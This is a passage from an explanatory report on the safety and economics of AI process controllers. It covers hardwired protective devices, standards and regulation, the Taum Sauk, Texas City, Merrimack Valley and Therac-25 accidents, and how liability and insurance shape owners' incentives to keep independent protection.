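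A filter is therefore more useful in front of a hardwired device than in place of one. Suppose the invented plant's AI controller would drive the pressure dangerously high once every two years, and a filter stopped 90% of those events. One event would get past the filter every 20 years, but with the switch behind it, one would get past both only about every 2,000 years.

### Fallback, human intervention and moving thresholds

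In joint guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies recommend something like this arrangement, though they don't specify hardwired devices. They advise companies to set performance and safety thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to add the AI's possible failures to their safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace it. Where AI actively changes control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person must step in.

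Operators can intervene only if they have time. If pressure in the invented plant rose by one bar a minute, it would go from 17.4 to 18.0 bar in 36 seconds. An operator who had to notice the alarm, understand the AI's action and overrule it would probably be too late.

CISA also says that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds "can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection" for more complicated faults. An anomaly detector is trained on normal operation and reacts when a combination of readings is unusual, rather than when one reading passes a fixed limit such as 18.0 bar. It could detect a blocked pipe while the pressure is still only 17.2 bar, and it might allow a harmless peak above the fixed limit.

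A fixed limit is much easier to test than a software detector. A technician can raise the pressure at a switch to 18.0 bar and see whether it acts, but nobody can test the detector on every unusual combination of readings. If engineers retrain the detector on recent data, it may also come to treat a slow, dangerous drift as normal.

False alarms are another difficulty, and CISA advises companies to compare their number with the number of real events. Suppose a detector checks the invented plant once a minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. That would be about five false alarms a year, or roughly ten for every real event if real events occurred once in two years. An operator might tolerate these as warnings, but they would cost about $5 million a year if each one tripped the plant. The guidance discusses only software thresholds, so it does not support replacing a relief valve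 with an anomaly detector.

### What independent protection saves in approval

Hardwired protection can reduce the cost of approving an AI controller, because the company has much less to prove about it. Suppose the invented plant's owner accepts a dangerous overpressure once in 10,000 years. Without independent protection, the AI controller must fail dangerously no more often than that. This rate falls in the third of four levels on the scale in IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, which EPRI reproduces. To demonstrate this rate from experience alone with 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 years of operation without a dangerous failure.

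If a switch and a relief valve back up the controller, and each fails independently on 1% of demands, the controller could fail dangerously once a year and the plant would still meet the target. About three years without a dangerous failure would be enough to show that the controller fails no more often than that. Few companies would accept a controller that bad, but the example shows how much the two devices reduce the evidence needed about the controller itself.

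International standards broadly support this reasoning but don't yet settle it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that can affect one only indirectly, and AI that can't affect one at all. An AI controller in front of a hardwired switch can't stop the switch from working, but it can make the switch have to act more often, so an assessor would probably treat its effect as indirect. The report gives only guidance, and a later specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements. CISA noted in December 2025 that existing international AI standards mostly suit office and internet systems rather than industrial plants.

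The EU's AI Act makes mistakes about the distinction more expensive. As adopted in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Such a component can count as high-risk if it helps run water, gas, heating or electricity supplies, or if it belongs to a product, such as pressure equipment, that already needs outside certification. High-risk systems require risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight.

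An AI controller that only optimizes output could still meet the second part of that definition if its failure could burst a vessel. Independent protection gives the company a good argument that such a failure couldn't burst one, but it doesn't guarantee an exemption. These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so a company should check the dates in force before budgeting for approval.

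Nuclear plants offer a precedent for spending less on approval of equipment outside the safety systems. NEI, the US industry's trade association, says in *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades* that owners spent 20 years installing digital turbine and feedwater controls in that category, while upgrades to safety systems lagged. In *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems*, Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze (2026) propose a similar division for AI in reactors and particle accelerators. Under their proposal, only a fixed safety layer has the authority to block actions, and the AI moves from advising to acting under supervision and then to acting alone as evidence accumulates. They work for a nuclear technology company that offers such systems, and they give no approval costs.

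Fixed limits may save the most money after installation, because companies retrain AI controllers. If the hypothetical plant's controller were part of its protection, every new version might need an independent safety review. At $250,000 per review, reviewing four new versions a year would cost $1.0 million, more than the $0.8 million gained from using the controller.

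## Plants where protection was removed, left out or weakened

Official investigators have examined accidents involving a reservoir, a refinery, a gas network and a radiation therapy machine in which protection was missing, weak or badly placed. None involved an AI controller, but they can still help a company value a protective device if the records show whether the device would have stopped the accident and whether it was missing because the owner wanted to earn or save money. The records usually contain better evidence of whether the device would have worked than of why it was missing.

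### Taum Sauk, 2005

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri pumps water to a mountaintop reservoir at night and releases it through turbines during the day. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water poured over the wall and washed away the rock beneath, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) puts the peak flow at 273,000 cubic feet (about 7,700 cubic metres) per second. The flood destroyed the home of a state park's superintendent and badly damaged the park, but nobody died.

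This case is the closest of the four to a plant that runs near a limit to earn more. The owner, AmerenUE, had kept the water at least two feet (60 cm) below the lowest part of the wall. After it installed a new liner in late 2004, it kept the water only one foot below.

It isn't clear that anyone decided to raise the water level by a foot. According to AmerenUE, the wall and the gauge attached to it had sunk by about a foot over the years, so when operators read 1,596 feet above sea level, the water was really at 1,595. In 2004 the company replaced the old gauge with accurate markings but kept 1,596 as its target, which reduced the margin by a foot.

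That foot wasn't worth much. It held little more than 1% of the reservoir's water, enough to generate roughly 40 megawatt-hours. At $40 per megawatt-hour, using it every day would bring in about $0.6 million a year, before the cost of pumping. The true figure may be lower, because sediment had shrunk the lower reservoir until it could no longer hold all the water from the upper one. On days when the lower reservoir's capacity limited generation, an extra foot of water in the upper one would have earned little or nothing.

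The level readings were also inaccurate. Pressure sensors in a plastic pipe on the reservoir's inner slope measured the depth, and even when working properly they could be wrong by 0.58 feet, more than half of the remaining margin. Then the pipe's fastenings failed, and the pipe bowed sideways and lifted the sensors, which made them read too low.

On 25 September 2005, wind drove waves over the wall. Staff added 0.4 feet to the readings, found the bent pipe a week later, and on 7 October lowered the pumps' shutoff level by two feet. But the pipe kept moving, and on the morning of the accident the sensors read about four feet too low. AmerenUE had finished designing a stronger mounting in October, but it had trouble booking a diver and expected to install it in spring.

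Lowering the water another four feet until then would probably have prevented the accident. At the same $40 per megawatt-hour, it would have cost at most about $6,500 a day, or $0.4 million by 14 December.

### The backup probes at Taum Sauk

A backup should have stopped the pumps when the level readings failed. Until 2004, the backup used a float with mercury switches, and relays at the plant to shut down the pumps. AmerenUE replaced the switches with two probes that send a signal when water touches them, and the relays with programmable controllers. In effect, a programmable trip replaced protection that had relied much more on fixed wiring.

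The new probes sat so close to the normal water level that they caused false trips. Staff and a contractor raised them and added a rule that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds to trigger a trip. Originally, either probe could stop the pumps, but the contractor also changed the program to require both to be wet. With the invented plant's sensors, requiring both would raise the probability of failure on demand from 0.06% to about 2%.

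| Taum Sauk upper reservoir | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| Probes as first installed, November 2004 | 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 |
| Probes on the December 2004 drawing | 1,596.7 and 1,596.9 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Probes as staff found them, September 2005 | 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 |
| Estimated peak water level, 14 December 2005 | 1,597.6–1,597.8 |

When water reached the lower probe, it was already about five inches above the lowest part of the wall. If either probe could have stopped the pumps after 10 seconds, it would have kept at least another 3.6 inches of water from going over, according to FERC's calculations, but the dam might still have failed.

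The height of the probes mattered more than the delay or the rule that both probes had to be wet. At the heights on the December 2004 drawing, the trip would have stopped the last pump with the water less than half an inch below the top, even with the delay and the rule. If one wet probe had been enough, the water would have stopped almost three inches below the top.

Staff can raise a float switch too, so fixed wiring would not have solved this problem, but it would have made the other changes harder. Adding a delay or changing the voting rule in a relay circuit requires new parts or rewiring. At Taum Sauk the contractor made both changes by editing a program, and FERC found no record of the technical reasoning. The program also contained a misspelled label that stopped one of the two pumps from receiving the probes' signal. The error made no difference that morning because that pump was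 already off.

A spillway would very probably have prevented the breach even if the sensors and probes failed. The original designers left it out because almost no water could enter the reservoir except through the pumps, which the level controls were supposed to shut off. The spillway would have had to carry about 5,000 cubic feet a second down a mountainside with both pumps running. Ameren included one when it rebuilt the reservoir, which reopened in 2010.

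The utility's parent company, Ameren, agreed to pay Missouri $180 million in cash and property (Leonard, 2007, *Ameren announces $180M settlement in Taum Sauk case*). Ameren's breakdown includes up to $52 million for further clean-up and restoration and $18 million for a trail extension. The utility also settled with FERC for $15 million. Together, the two settlements equal more than 300 years of revenue from the extra foot of water.

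The evidence about motive is weaker. Employees raised the probes to keep the plant running at full capacity, according to a police report described in the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. FERC says they did it to avoid false trips. Both could be true, since a false trip stops the pumps before the reservoir is full. But the contractor could not explain to investigators how he chose the probes' height in December 2004, and nobody documented the later move to 1,597.4 feet.

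The position of the probes is somewhat uncertain because an unknown employee removed them right after the collapse. St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007) reports that water never touched them, but FERC estimated that the water peaked slightly above the lower probe.

### BP Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. During a startup, operators had overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The relief valves opened and protected the tower from high pressure, as CSB explains in a digest of its investigation. But they discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases, and its vent stack opened straight into the air. The drum overflowed, liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour exploded.

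The drum lacked a protective connection to a flare. CSB found that the refinery's own safety standards had banned new vent stacks since 1977. The standards also called for connecting existing drums to a flare or a closed system when the plant outgrew them or made major modifications.

"Cost considerations" discouraged refinery officials from replacing the drum with a flare system, according to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*. BP had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries after it merged with the previous owner, Amoco, in 1999. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* adds that executives issued a "challenge" in late 2004 to cut budgets by another 25% for 2005.

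BP's cuts may have prolonged the problem, but they did not create it. The drum dated from the 1950s, long before the 2005 budget, and Amoco had run the refinery without the flare connection for decades. The owners saved the price of new equipment, which is a different gain from the one expected from an AI controller. There is no sign that they left out the flare to run the tower closer to a limit.

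The CSB concluded that a flare system would have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. BP's own investigators largely agreed. They listed the design of the blowdown stack among four factors without which they believed the accident would not have happened, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). Their finding is more convincing because BP had little to gain from it.

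CSB also found that the drum was too small for the liquid it received, so a flare connected to the same drum might have been overwhelmed. The company would have needed a properly sized system. All 15 victims died in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum. Moving the trailers would probably have saved most of the victims without any new protective equipment.

Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion, and BP later paid a $50 million criminal fine. The refinery also had a record of earlier incidents, which most companies lack when they try to value protection. From 1994 to 2004, the same blowdown system had eight serious incidents, about 0.7 a year, and the stack caught fire in two of them.

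If a properly sized flare system had cost $20 million and lasted 20 years (both figures are invented), it would have cost $1 million a year. It would have paid for itself if more than about one such incident in 1,100 led to a $1.5 billion loss. There were two fires in eight incidents, so it would have been hard to argue that the odds of such a loss were that low.

### The Merrimack Valley gas network, 2018

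On 13 September 2018, gas entered homes in and around Lawrence, Massachusetts, at far too high a pressure, causing fires and explosions. One person died and about 20 others went to hospital. The official account is *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates pipeline accidents.

The network belonged to Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource. It delivered gas at 0.5 pounds per square inch (0.03 bar), which is low enough for household appliances, so homes on it would usually have no pressure regulator. The Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2020) describes the protection at the stations that fed the network, which each had two regulators in series. A "worker" normally controlled the pressure, and a "monitor" was there to take over if the worker failed. Each regulator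 had its own sensing line, a small tube that connected it to the downstream main so that it could respond to the pressure there.

A crew replaced an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one and disconnected the old pipe while the regulators' sensing lines were still attached to it. As pressure in the old pipe fell, the regulators responded as they would to a pressure drop across the whole network, opening fully and letting in high-pressure gas (GlobalSpec, *Gas line project was 'done wrong' and led to disaster*).

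Hardwired protection was not enough in this case. Regulators of this kind work by gas pressure and springs, and no software error or attack was involved. The second regulator was there in case the first one broke, but both were measuring the pressure in the wrong pipe. The invented plant would have the same weakness if its switch and the AI controller's sensor shared one connection to the vessel.

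A relief valve or an automatic shutoff valve that measured pressure at the station's outlet would probably have prevented the disaster. The relief valve would have needed enough capacity to vent the flow from two fully open regulators. The NTSB blamed Columbia Gas's "weak engineering management" first and named inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing factor. Moving the sensing lines to the new main before disconnecting the old one would have been the cheaper remedy.

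There is little evidence that pursuit of gain explains the missing protection. NTSB found that the project's engineering work package did not consider the sensing lines at all, which looks like an oversight, and its findings don't describe anyone pricing independent protection and rejecting it. However, according to ENR's *Mass gas leak follows NTSB final report call for reforms*, NiSource had warned its subsidiaries in 2015 that overpressurized lines "may lead to a catastrophic event".

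Columbia Gas pleaded guilty to a federal crime, paid a $53 million fine and agreed to a $143 million settlement with residents and businesses. It also had to shut off gas to 10,894 customers. Its parent company, NiSource, then sold the Massachusetts business to another utility, Eversource.

Afterwards, the NTSB recommended that regulators make sure low-pressure networks can withstand any single operator error or equipment failure. The recommendation doesn't include a cost, and actual spending on independent protection is the least well documented part of this case. If a device cost $100,000 per station and a network had ten stations (both figures invented), protecting it would cost $1 million. Counting only the $143 million settlement as the loss avoided, that would be worthwhile if the chance of a similar accident over the devices' life was more than 0.7%.

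### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine, not a plant, but it offers the closest available comparison between hardware and software protection. It treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had sold an earlier model, the Therac-20, that used some of the same software. The standard investigation is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

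To make X-rays, the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one it used for electron treatment. A metal target in the beam's path turned the electrons into X-rays. Without the target in place, the strong beam could reach a patient. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the same checks.

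Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, which killed at least three of them. Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register the correction. Leveson and Turner report that one patient probably received 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) instead of the intended 180.

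The Therac-20 had the same software fault, but its hardware prevented overdoses. At a teaching centre in Chicago, new students often typed unusual sequences of commands that blew fuses and tripped breakers. Staff treated this as a nuisance until a physicist there heard about the Tyler accidents and reproduced the fault.

The same error is rarely seen both with and without hardware interlocks. For the Tyler accidents, the comparison is strong evidence that the missing interlocks would have protected the patients. The evidence is less direct for the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, because a different software fault caused it. AECL's eventual repairs included new hardware protection as well as corrected software.

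There is much less evidence about money. Leveson and Turner observe that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks weren't worth the expense, but they don't reproduce any calculation by AECL. The company may simply have trusted its software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the figure. Injured patients and their families sued and settled out of court, so the amounts aren't public.

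The interlocks on the Therac-20 also hid the software fault, because the absence of injuries made the software look safer than it was. A company could make the same mistake with an AI controller if it took years of safe operation behind a pressure switch as evidence that it no longer needed the switch. The invented plant's switch develops a hidden fault only about once in 50 years. Even if the controller raised the pressure enough to trip the switch every day, the plant would have about a 94% chance of going three years without the switch failing.

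Engineers are more likely to overlook a protective action that costs little, such as a blown fuse or a software limit overriding the AI, than daily trips that cost $1 million each. Before removing any layer, they need to know how often it acted and why. They should also recheck actions that staff recorded as false trips.

### What accident reports leave out

These four cases can't show how dangerous it usually is to weaken protection, because investigators study accidents. If a company raises a trip setting or removes a device and no accident follows, there is normally no investigation and often no public record of the change.

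Suppose plants that weakened their protection each earned an extra $2 million a year and had four accidents between them, each costing $1 billion. If the plants had run for a combined 400 years, the expected cost of accidents was $10 million per plant per year, five times the gain. If they had run for 40,000 years, it was $0.1 million, a twentieth of the gain, even though the four accident reports would be the same. An assessor would also have to subtract the accidents that would have happened even with the protection in place.

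Taum Sauk shows how little outsiders may know about even a regulated plant. AmerenUE did not tell FERC about the waves that went over the wall in September 2005, the repairs or the changes to the level readings. FERC's investigators discovered them only after the reservoir collapsed.

The gap in the records can also make protection look less valuable than it is. When a relief valve opens and the vessel survives, the event may appear only in a maintenance log. After Texas City, CSB issued 26 recommendations, which it would not have written for a refinery that had paid for a flare in time. AIHA (2025) reports that the agency had closed 25 of them 20 years later.

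Hindsight also introduces bias, because investigators who know how an accident happened can nearly always name a device that would have stopped it. Before the accident, that device was one of many the company might have bought. The eight earlier incidents at Texas City are useful evidence because information about them was available before the accident.

Better evidence comes from groups that see both the machines that had losses and those that never did. Insurers see both, which is one reason their acceptance of electronic overspeed trips on turbines is stronger evidence than a handful of accident reports would be. A company with many similar plants could gather comparable evidence by listing every change to its protection over the past 20 years, including those that caused no trouble, and counting the trips and near misses that followed.

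### No published case with an AI controller

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe an AI controller triggering a working plant's protective devices in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from simulations such as Alhazmi's, where a few runs ended in a trip.

This absence is only weak evidence that AI controllers are safe. Plants rarely have to disclose a trip that hurts nobody, and they might log it as "high pressure" without noting which controller was running. Even 100 plant-years of AI control without a serious accident would be compatible with a true rate of one serious accident every 33 years at each plant.

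A company considering an AI controller can ask the vendor for trip records from existing sites that show whether the AI was in control when each trip occurred. It should also ask for the hours of operation, because a list of trips, like a collection of accident reports, doesn't show how often such events happen.

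## Working out who pays when protection is removed

A company that removes a relief valve from a pressure vessel collects the extra earnings every year. If the vessel later bursts, most of the loss may fall on other people. So an owner and a neighbour can disagree about removing the valve even if they accept the same estimate of the risk.

### Who gains and who is exposed

| Party | Gain if the fixed devices go | Exposure if the vessel bursts |
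|---|---|---|
| Owner | Extra output | The plant, lost production, and claims up to what the company can pay |
| AI vendor | A share of the savings, under some contracts | Whatever the contract and liability law impose |
| Workers | Perhaps a bonus or a more secure job | Death, injury, loss of the job |
| Neighbours | Little, unless they also work there or buy from the plant | Death, injury, damaged homes, evacuation |
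| Customers | Lower prices, if the owner passes the gain on | Interrupted supply |
| Insurers | Possibly higher premiums | Claims up to the policy limit |
| The state | Tax on the extra profit | Emergency response, clean-up, claims nobody else pays |

Neighbours can lose money even if nothing bursts. LA School Report's *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*, a commentary, describes a chemical tank in greater Los Angeles that was at risk of exploding over a Memorial Day weekend, forcing 50,000 residents to evacuate. If each of them lost $200 in wages and expenses (an invented figure), the evacuation cost them $10 million in total.

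### The invented plant without its fixed devices

Suppose no other limit constrains the invented plant. The company has fitted the pilot-operated valve and raised the pressure switch to 19.0 bar, and the AI controller holds the average at 18.4 bar. The company now considers replacing both the switch and the valve with a programmable trip at 19.6 bar. The average could then rise by 0.6 bar to 19.0 bar, which would earn an extra $1.2 million a year. The pressure-vessel code might not allow this for an ordinary gas, but the calculation shows what each party has at stake.

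The first cost is the risk of random failure:

1. Dangerous upsets happen 0.1 times a year, and each layer of protection fails on 1% of demands.
2. With the switch and the valve, the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.
3. With only the programmable trip, it bursts 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.
4. Removing the fixed devices therefore adds about 0.00099 ruptures a year.
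5. A rupture costs $500 million, of which the owner bears $100 million. The added risk costs society $495,000 a year and the owner $99,000.

If random failure were the only danger, society would gain $705,000 a year from the change, and the owner would gain about $1.1 million.

The second cost is the risk of attack. Someone who took over both the AI controller and the programmable trip could burst the vessel without waiting for a random failure. With the fixed devices in place, the same attack would succeed only if both devices also failed, which has a chance of one in 10,000, so the calculation can ignore it. The yearly chance of attack at which removal stops paying is:

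break-even chance = (yearly gain − yearly cost of random failures) / cost of a rupture

For society, this is ($1.2 million − $0.495 million) / $500 million, which is about 0.14% a year, or one successful attack roughly every 700 years. For the owner, it is ($1.2 million − $0.099 million) / $100 million, which is about 1.1% a year, or one roughly every 90 years.

Between those two figures, the owner profits from a decision that makes society worse off. At a 0.5% annual chance of a successful attack, the owner would gain about $0.6 million a year and everyone else would lose about $2.4 million.

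Experience can't easily show whether a plant's rate of successful attacks is below society's threshold of 0.14% a year. If 200 similar plants ran for five years without a successful attack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% a year. That record would reassure the owner, whose threshold is 1.1%, but it wouldn't rule out a rate above society's threshold.

The threshold also applies to accidents that make control and the trip fail together, such as a faulty software update to both. An assessor should add the chance of such accidents to the chance of an attack before comparing the total with the threshold.

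Changing the inputs moves the two thresholds by very different amounts:

| Change from the base case (all figures invented) | Added random cost to society, per year | Break-even chance, society | Break-even chance, owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 million | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| Closer running doubles dangerous upsets to 0.2 a year | $1.0 million | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| The AI controller causes 0.5 dangerous upsets a year, with or without the devices | $2.5 million | Never pays | 0.7% |
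| The programmable trip fails on only 0.1% of demands | $0.05 million | 0.23% | 1.2% |
| A rupture costs $2 billion, and the owner still bears $100 million | $2.0 million | Never pays | 1.1% |
| Another limit halves the gain to $0.6 million | $0.5 million | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| The owner bears $300 million of the $500 million | $0.5 million | 0.14% | 0.3% |

The second row is probably more realistic than the base case, because a smaller upset can raise the pressure to the vessel's rating from 19.0 bar than from 18.4 bar. The $2 billion row is the most worrying, because the harm is four times as large but the owner's threshold stays the same.

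The company should also check whether it needs to remove the relief valve. Some pilot-operated valves allow operation up to 98% of the set pressure. With one of these, the plant could in principle earn the same $1.2 million and keep its relief protection. But a valve that opened 3% early would vent about 34 times a year from ordinary pressure swings, so technicians would have to set it more precisely than the code requires.

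### Why a firm that can't pay takes too little care

The owner's threshold is so much higher because the owner bears only a fifth of the loss. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation. A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court orders it to pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring $100,000 of liability the same as one that would bring $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way.

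In a simplified form of the model, society wants a firm to choose the level of care that makes the first of these sums as small as possible, but the firm minimizes the second:

society's cost = cost of care + probability of accident × harm

firm's cost = cost of care + probability of accident × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

Each extra dollar spent on care lowers the probability of harm by less than the one before. Society would want the firm to keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. A firm whose assets are a fifth of the harm stops when the last dollar still prevents five dollars of expected harm. It would therefore refuse a device that prevented four dollars of expected harm for every dollar spent.

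Shavell also shows that such a firm may enter a hazardous business it should have avoided. In his example, a utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

The argument applies best to small operators and subsidiaries that own a single plant. BP absorbed more than $1.5 billion in losses after Texas City, so a company of that size would bear most of the loss from a $500 million rupture itself. Its managers might still take too much risk, since they would personally lose at most their jobs and reputations.

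Courts can reduce the problem by using a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless. Under strict liability, a firm pays whether or not it took care, so care only makes payment less likely. Under negligence, proper care removes the liability entirely, which is a stronger incentive. But this would hardly help at the invented plant, because the devices are so reliable that the owner's expected liability with them is only $1,000 a year under strict liability, compared with zero under negligence. Removing them raises it to $100,000 under either rule, so negligence adds only $1,000 a year to the incentive to keep them.

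### What insurance can correct

If an insurer covered the full $500 million loss, the fair premium for random failures, ignoring overheads, would be $5,000 a year with the fixed devices and $500,000 without them. Removing the devices would then cost the owner $495,000 a year, the full amount it costs society.

Few owners in this position would buy such a policy voluntarily, because four fifths of the premium would cover claims they could never have paid. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory, as many US states do for drivers and for employers whose workers may be injured.

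Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer doesn't notice that the switch and the valve are gone, the premium stays the same, so the owner keeps the whole $1.2 million and pays nothing for the added risk. Shavell expects insurers to link premiums to safety devices that they can verify cheaply, and to have more trouble linking them to behaviour such as staff training. In his example, a utility with $200 million in assets has to buy a $1 billion policy. With so much cover, it may skip extra inspections that wouldn't affect its premium.

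Fixed devices are easier for an inspector to verify, which is an argument for them separate from their reliability. An inspector can read a relief valve's set pressure on its tag and check the date of its last test, whereas a programmable trip's settings can be changed the day after the inspection.

The policy's exclusions also affect the owner's decision. Suppose the insurer charges correctly for random failures but excludes attacks, as some property policies do. The owner pays the full $495,000 for random failures but still risks only its own $100 million in an attack. Its break-even chance of an attack falls from 1.1% to about 0.7%, five times society's threshold. If the policy covered attacks and the insurer put their chance at 0.5% a year, removing the devices would add about $3.0 million to the premium, and the owner would keep them.

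A law could instead require the owner to have a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe care. Insurance then weakens the firm's incentive to take care, because the firm no longer pays for the accident and the premium leaves it with less to lose. But an asset requirement also shuts out firms that ought to operate. Requiring the invented plant's owner to have $500 million would close the plant even with both fixed devices in place, when the expected loss is only $5,000 a year. The best requirement is therefore lower than the full harm.

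Another option is to hold the parent company liable for its subsidiary. If the parent could pay the whole $500 million, its break-even chance would be 0.14%, the same as society's.

Direct regulation doesn't depend on an owner's assets, because a regulator can require rich and poor owners alike to install a relief valve. But the regulator must know which devices are worth their cost, and a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Shavell suspects that a combination of these policies would work best.

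### The US rule on chemical accidents

American regulators have argued about this kind of requirement for almost a decade (Reilly, 2026, *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first required some plants to study safer technologies in 2017, dropped the requirement in 2019 and brought back a stronger version in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed removing most of that version.

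The 2024 rule requires some refineries and chemical plants to install at least one practicable passive measure after each study, or other measures that protect at least as well. It covers plants within a mile of a similar plant, refineries that use highly toxic hydrogen fluoride in one process, and plants with a recent accident. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a passive measure works without human, mechanical or other energy input. Examples are dikes, blast walls and the design of a pressure vessel.

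That definition doesn't match hardwired protection. Alarms and safety shutdown systems count as active measures, and a pressure switch almost certainly would too. The rule might favour a vessel strong enough for any pressure the process can reach, but it doesn't favour a hardwired trip over a programmable one.

The proposal contains the best official case that required protection can cost too much. EPA estimates that fitting the measures would cost $168.7 million a year. Accidents at the plants concerned cost an average of $277.57 million a year from 2014 to 2023, so the measures would have to prevent at least 60% of that cost to pay for themselves. Including the cost of the studies raises the figure to 75%. EPA knows of no data suggesting that the measures would prevent even half of the accident costs, and it adds that changing a process can introduce new hazards.

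These percentages are probably too high, because the accident costs leave out some kinds of damage. They also depend on which accidents happened in one decade. One more $500 million accident would have raised the average annual cost by $50 million and lowered the 60% to about 51%.

EPA also points out that 72% of the 662 plants had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023, but that is weak evidence about rare disasters. The invented plant would have a 99.5% chance of going five years without a rupture even with its fixed devices removed. The 662 plants made up about 6% of regulated sites but had 27% of the accidents that affected people or property outside the fence, partly because a recent accident is one of the ways a plant gets into the group.

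The agency would leave most decisions about safer technology to owners, who it says are "in the best position" to make them. Owners know their plants best, but they may not bear most of the harm. For plants that have accidents, the agency would use inspections and enforcement. This could work well for frequent small releases, but it would come too late for a plant whose first serious accident destroys it.

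Earthjustice, a group that campaigns through the courts, says in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* that more than 175 million Americans live under the threat of chemical disasters. That number shows how many people have an interest in the rule, but not how likely any of them is to be harmed.

In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported about 31,000 public comments and forecast a final rule late in the year. No final rule had appeared by early December. Until one does, the existing duties apply, and the compliance date for the 2024 requirements is 10 May 2027. Companies have a reason to wait, since a measure they install now may turn out never to have been compulsory, but waiting may leave them only a few months to comply.

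### What the AI vendor stands to lose

Some vendors of energy-saving equipment take a share of the savings instead of a fixed price, and an AI vendor could do the same. Suppose the vendor at the invented plant receives 20% of any gain. If the company removes the fixed devices, the vendor earns another $240,000 a year. Unless the contract requires it to, the vendor pays nothing towards the cost of a rupture, so it has a reason to recommend removal at almost any level of risk.

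The owner could instead write the contract to pay only for gains that the AI achieves with all protective settings unchanged. The contract could also deduct the cost of trips, so that each $1 million trip would reduce the vendor's share by $200,000. A vendor paid this way would be less inclined to push the pressure toward the switch. The deduction would not help much with ruptures, because they are so rare that most contracts would end before one happened.

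Owners and vendors can also agree in advance who pays after an accident, but the agreement is worth no more than the vendor's assets. Pommey (2026) shows that when the parties may be unable to pay, the way a regulator divides penalties between them affects how much care they take. Economists usually find that the division doesn't matter, because the parties can adjust their contract to offset it. In some cases, the regulator should impose the whole penalty on the party that hired the other.

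New European law makes it harder for software makers to avoid paying for the harm their products cause. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers are liable for defective products without proof of fault. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

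The directive protects people more than businesses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for business. If a defective AI controller burst the invented plant's vessel in Europe, injured neighbours and people whose homes were damaged could claim from the vendor. The plant's owner could not use the directive to recover the cost of the vessel or the lost production, and would have to rely on its contract.

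A small vendor may be judgment-proof too. Suppose it has $10 million in assets and a defect in its AI would cause half of the added ruptures. Its expected loss is about $5,000 a year, compared with $240,000 in extra fees. The directive gives victims someone else to claim from, but it would barely change the incentive for a company of this size.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts other costs on makers of digital products. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). In contrast, under the joint guidance from CISA, owners and operators must manage the risks of AI in a plant. The guidance isn't binding, but a court might use it to judge whether an owner took reasonable care.

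### How utilities pass on the cost

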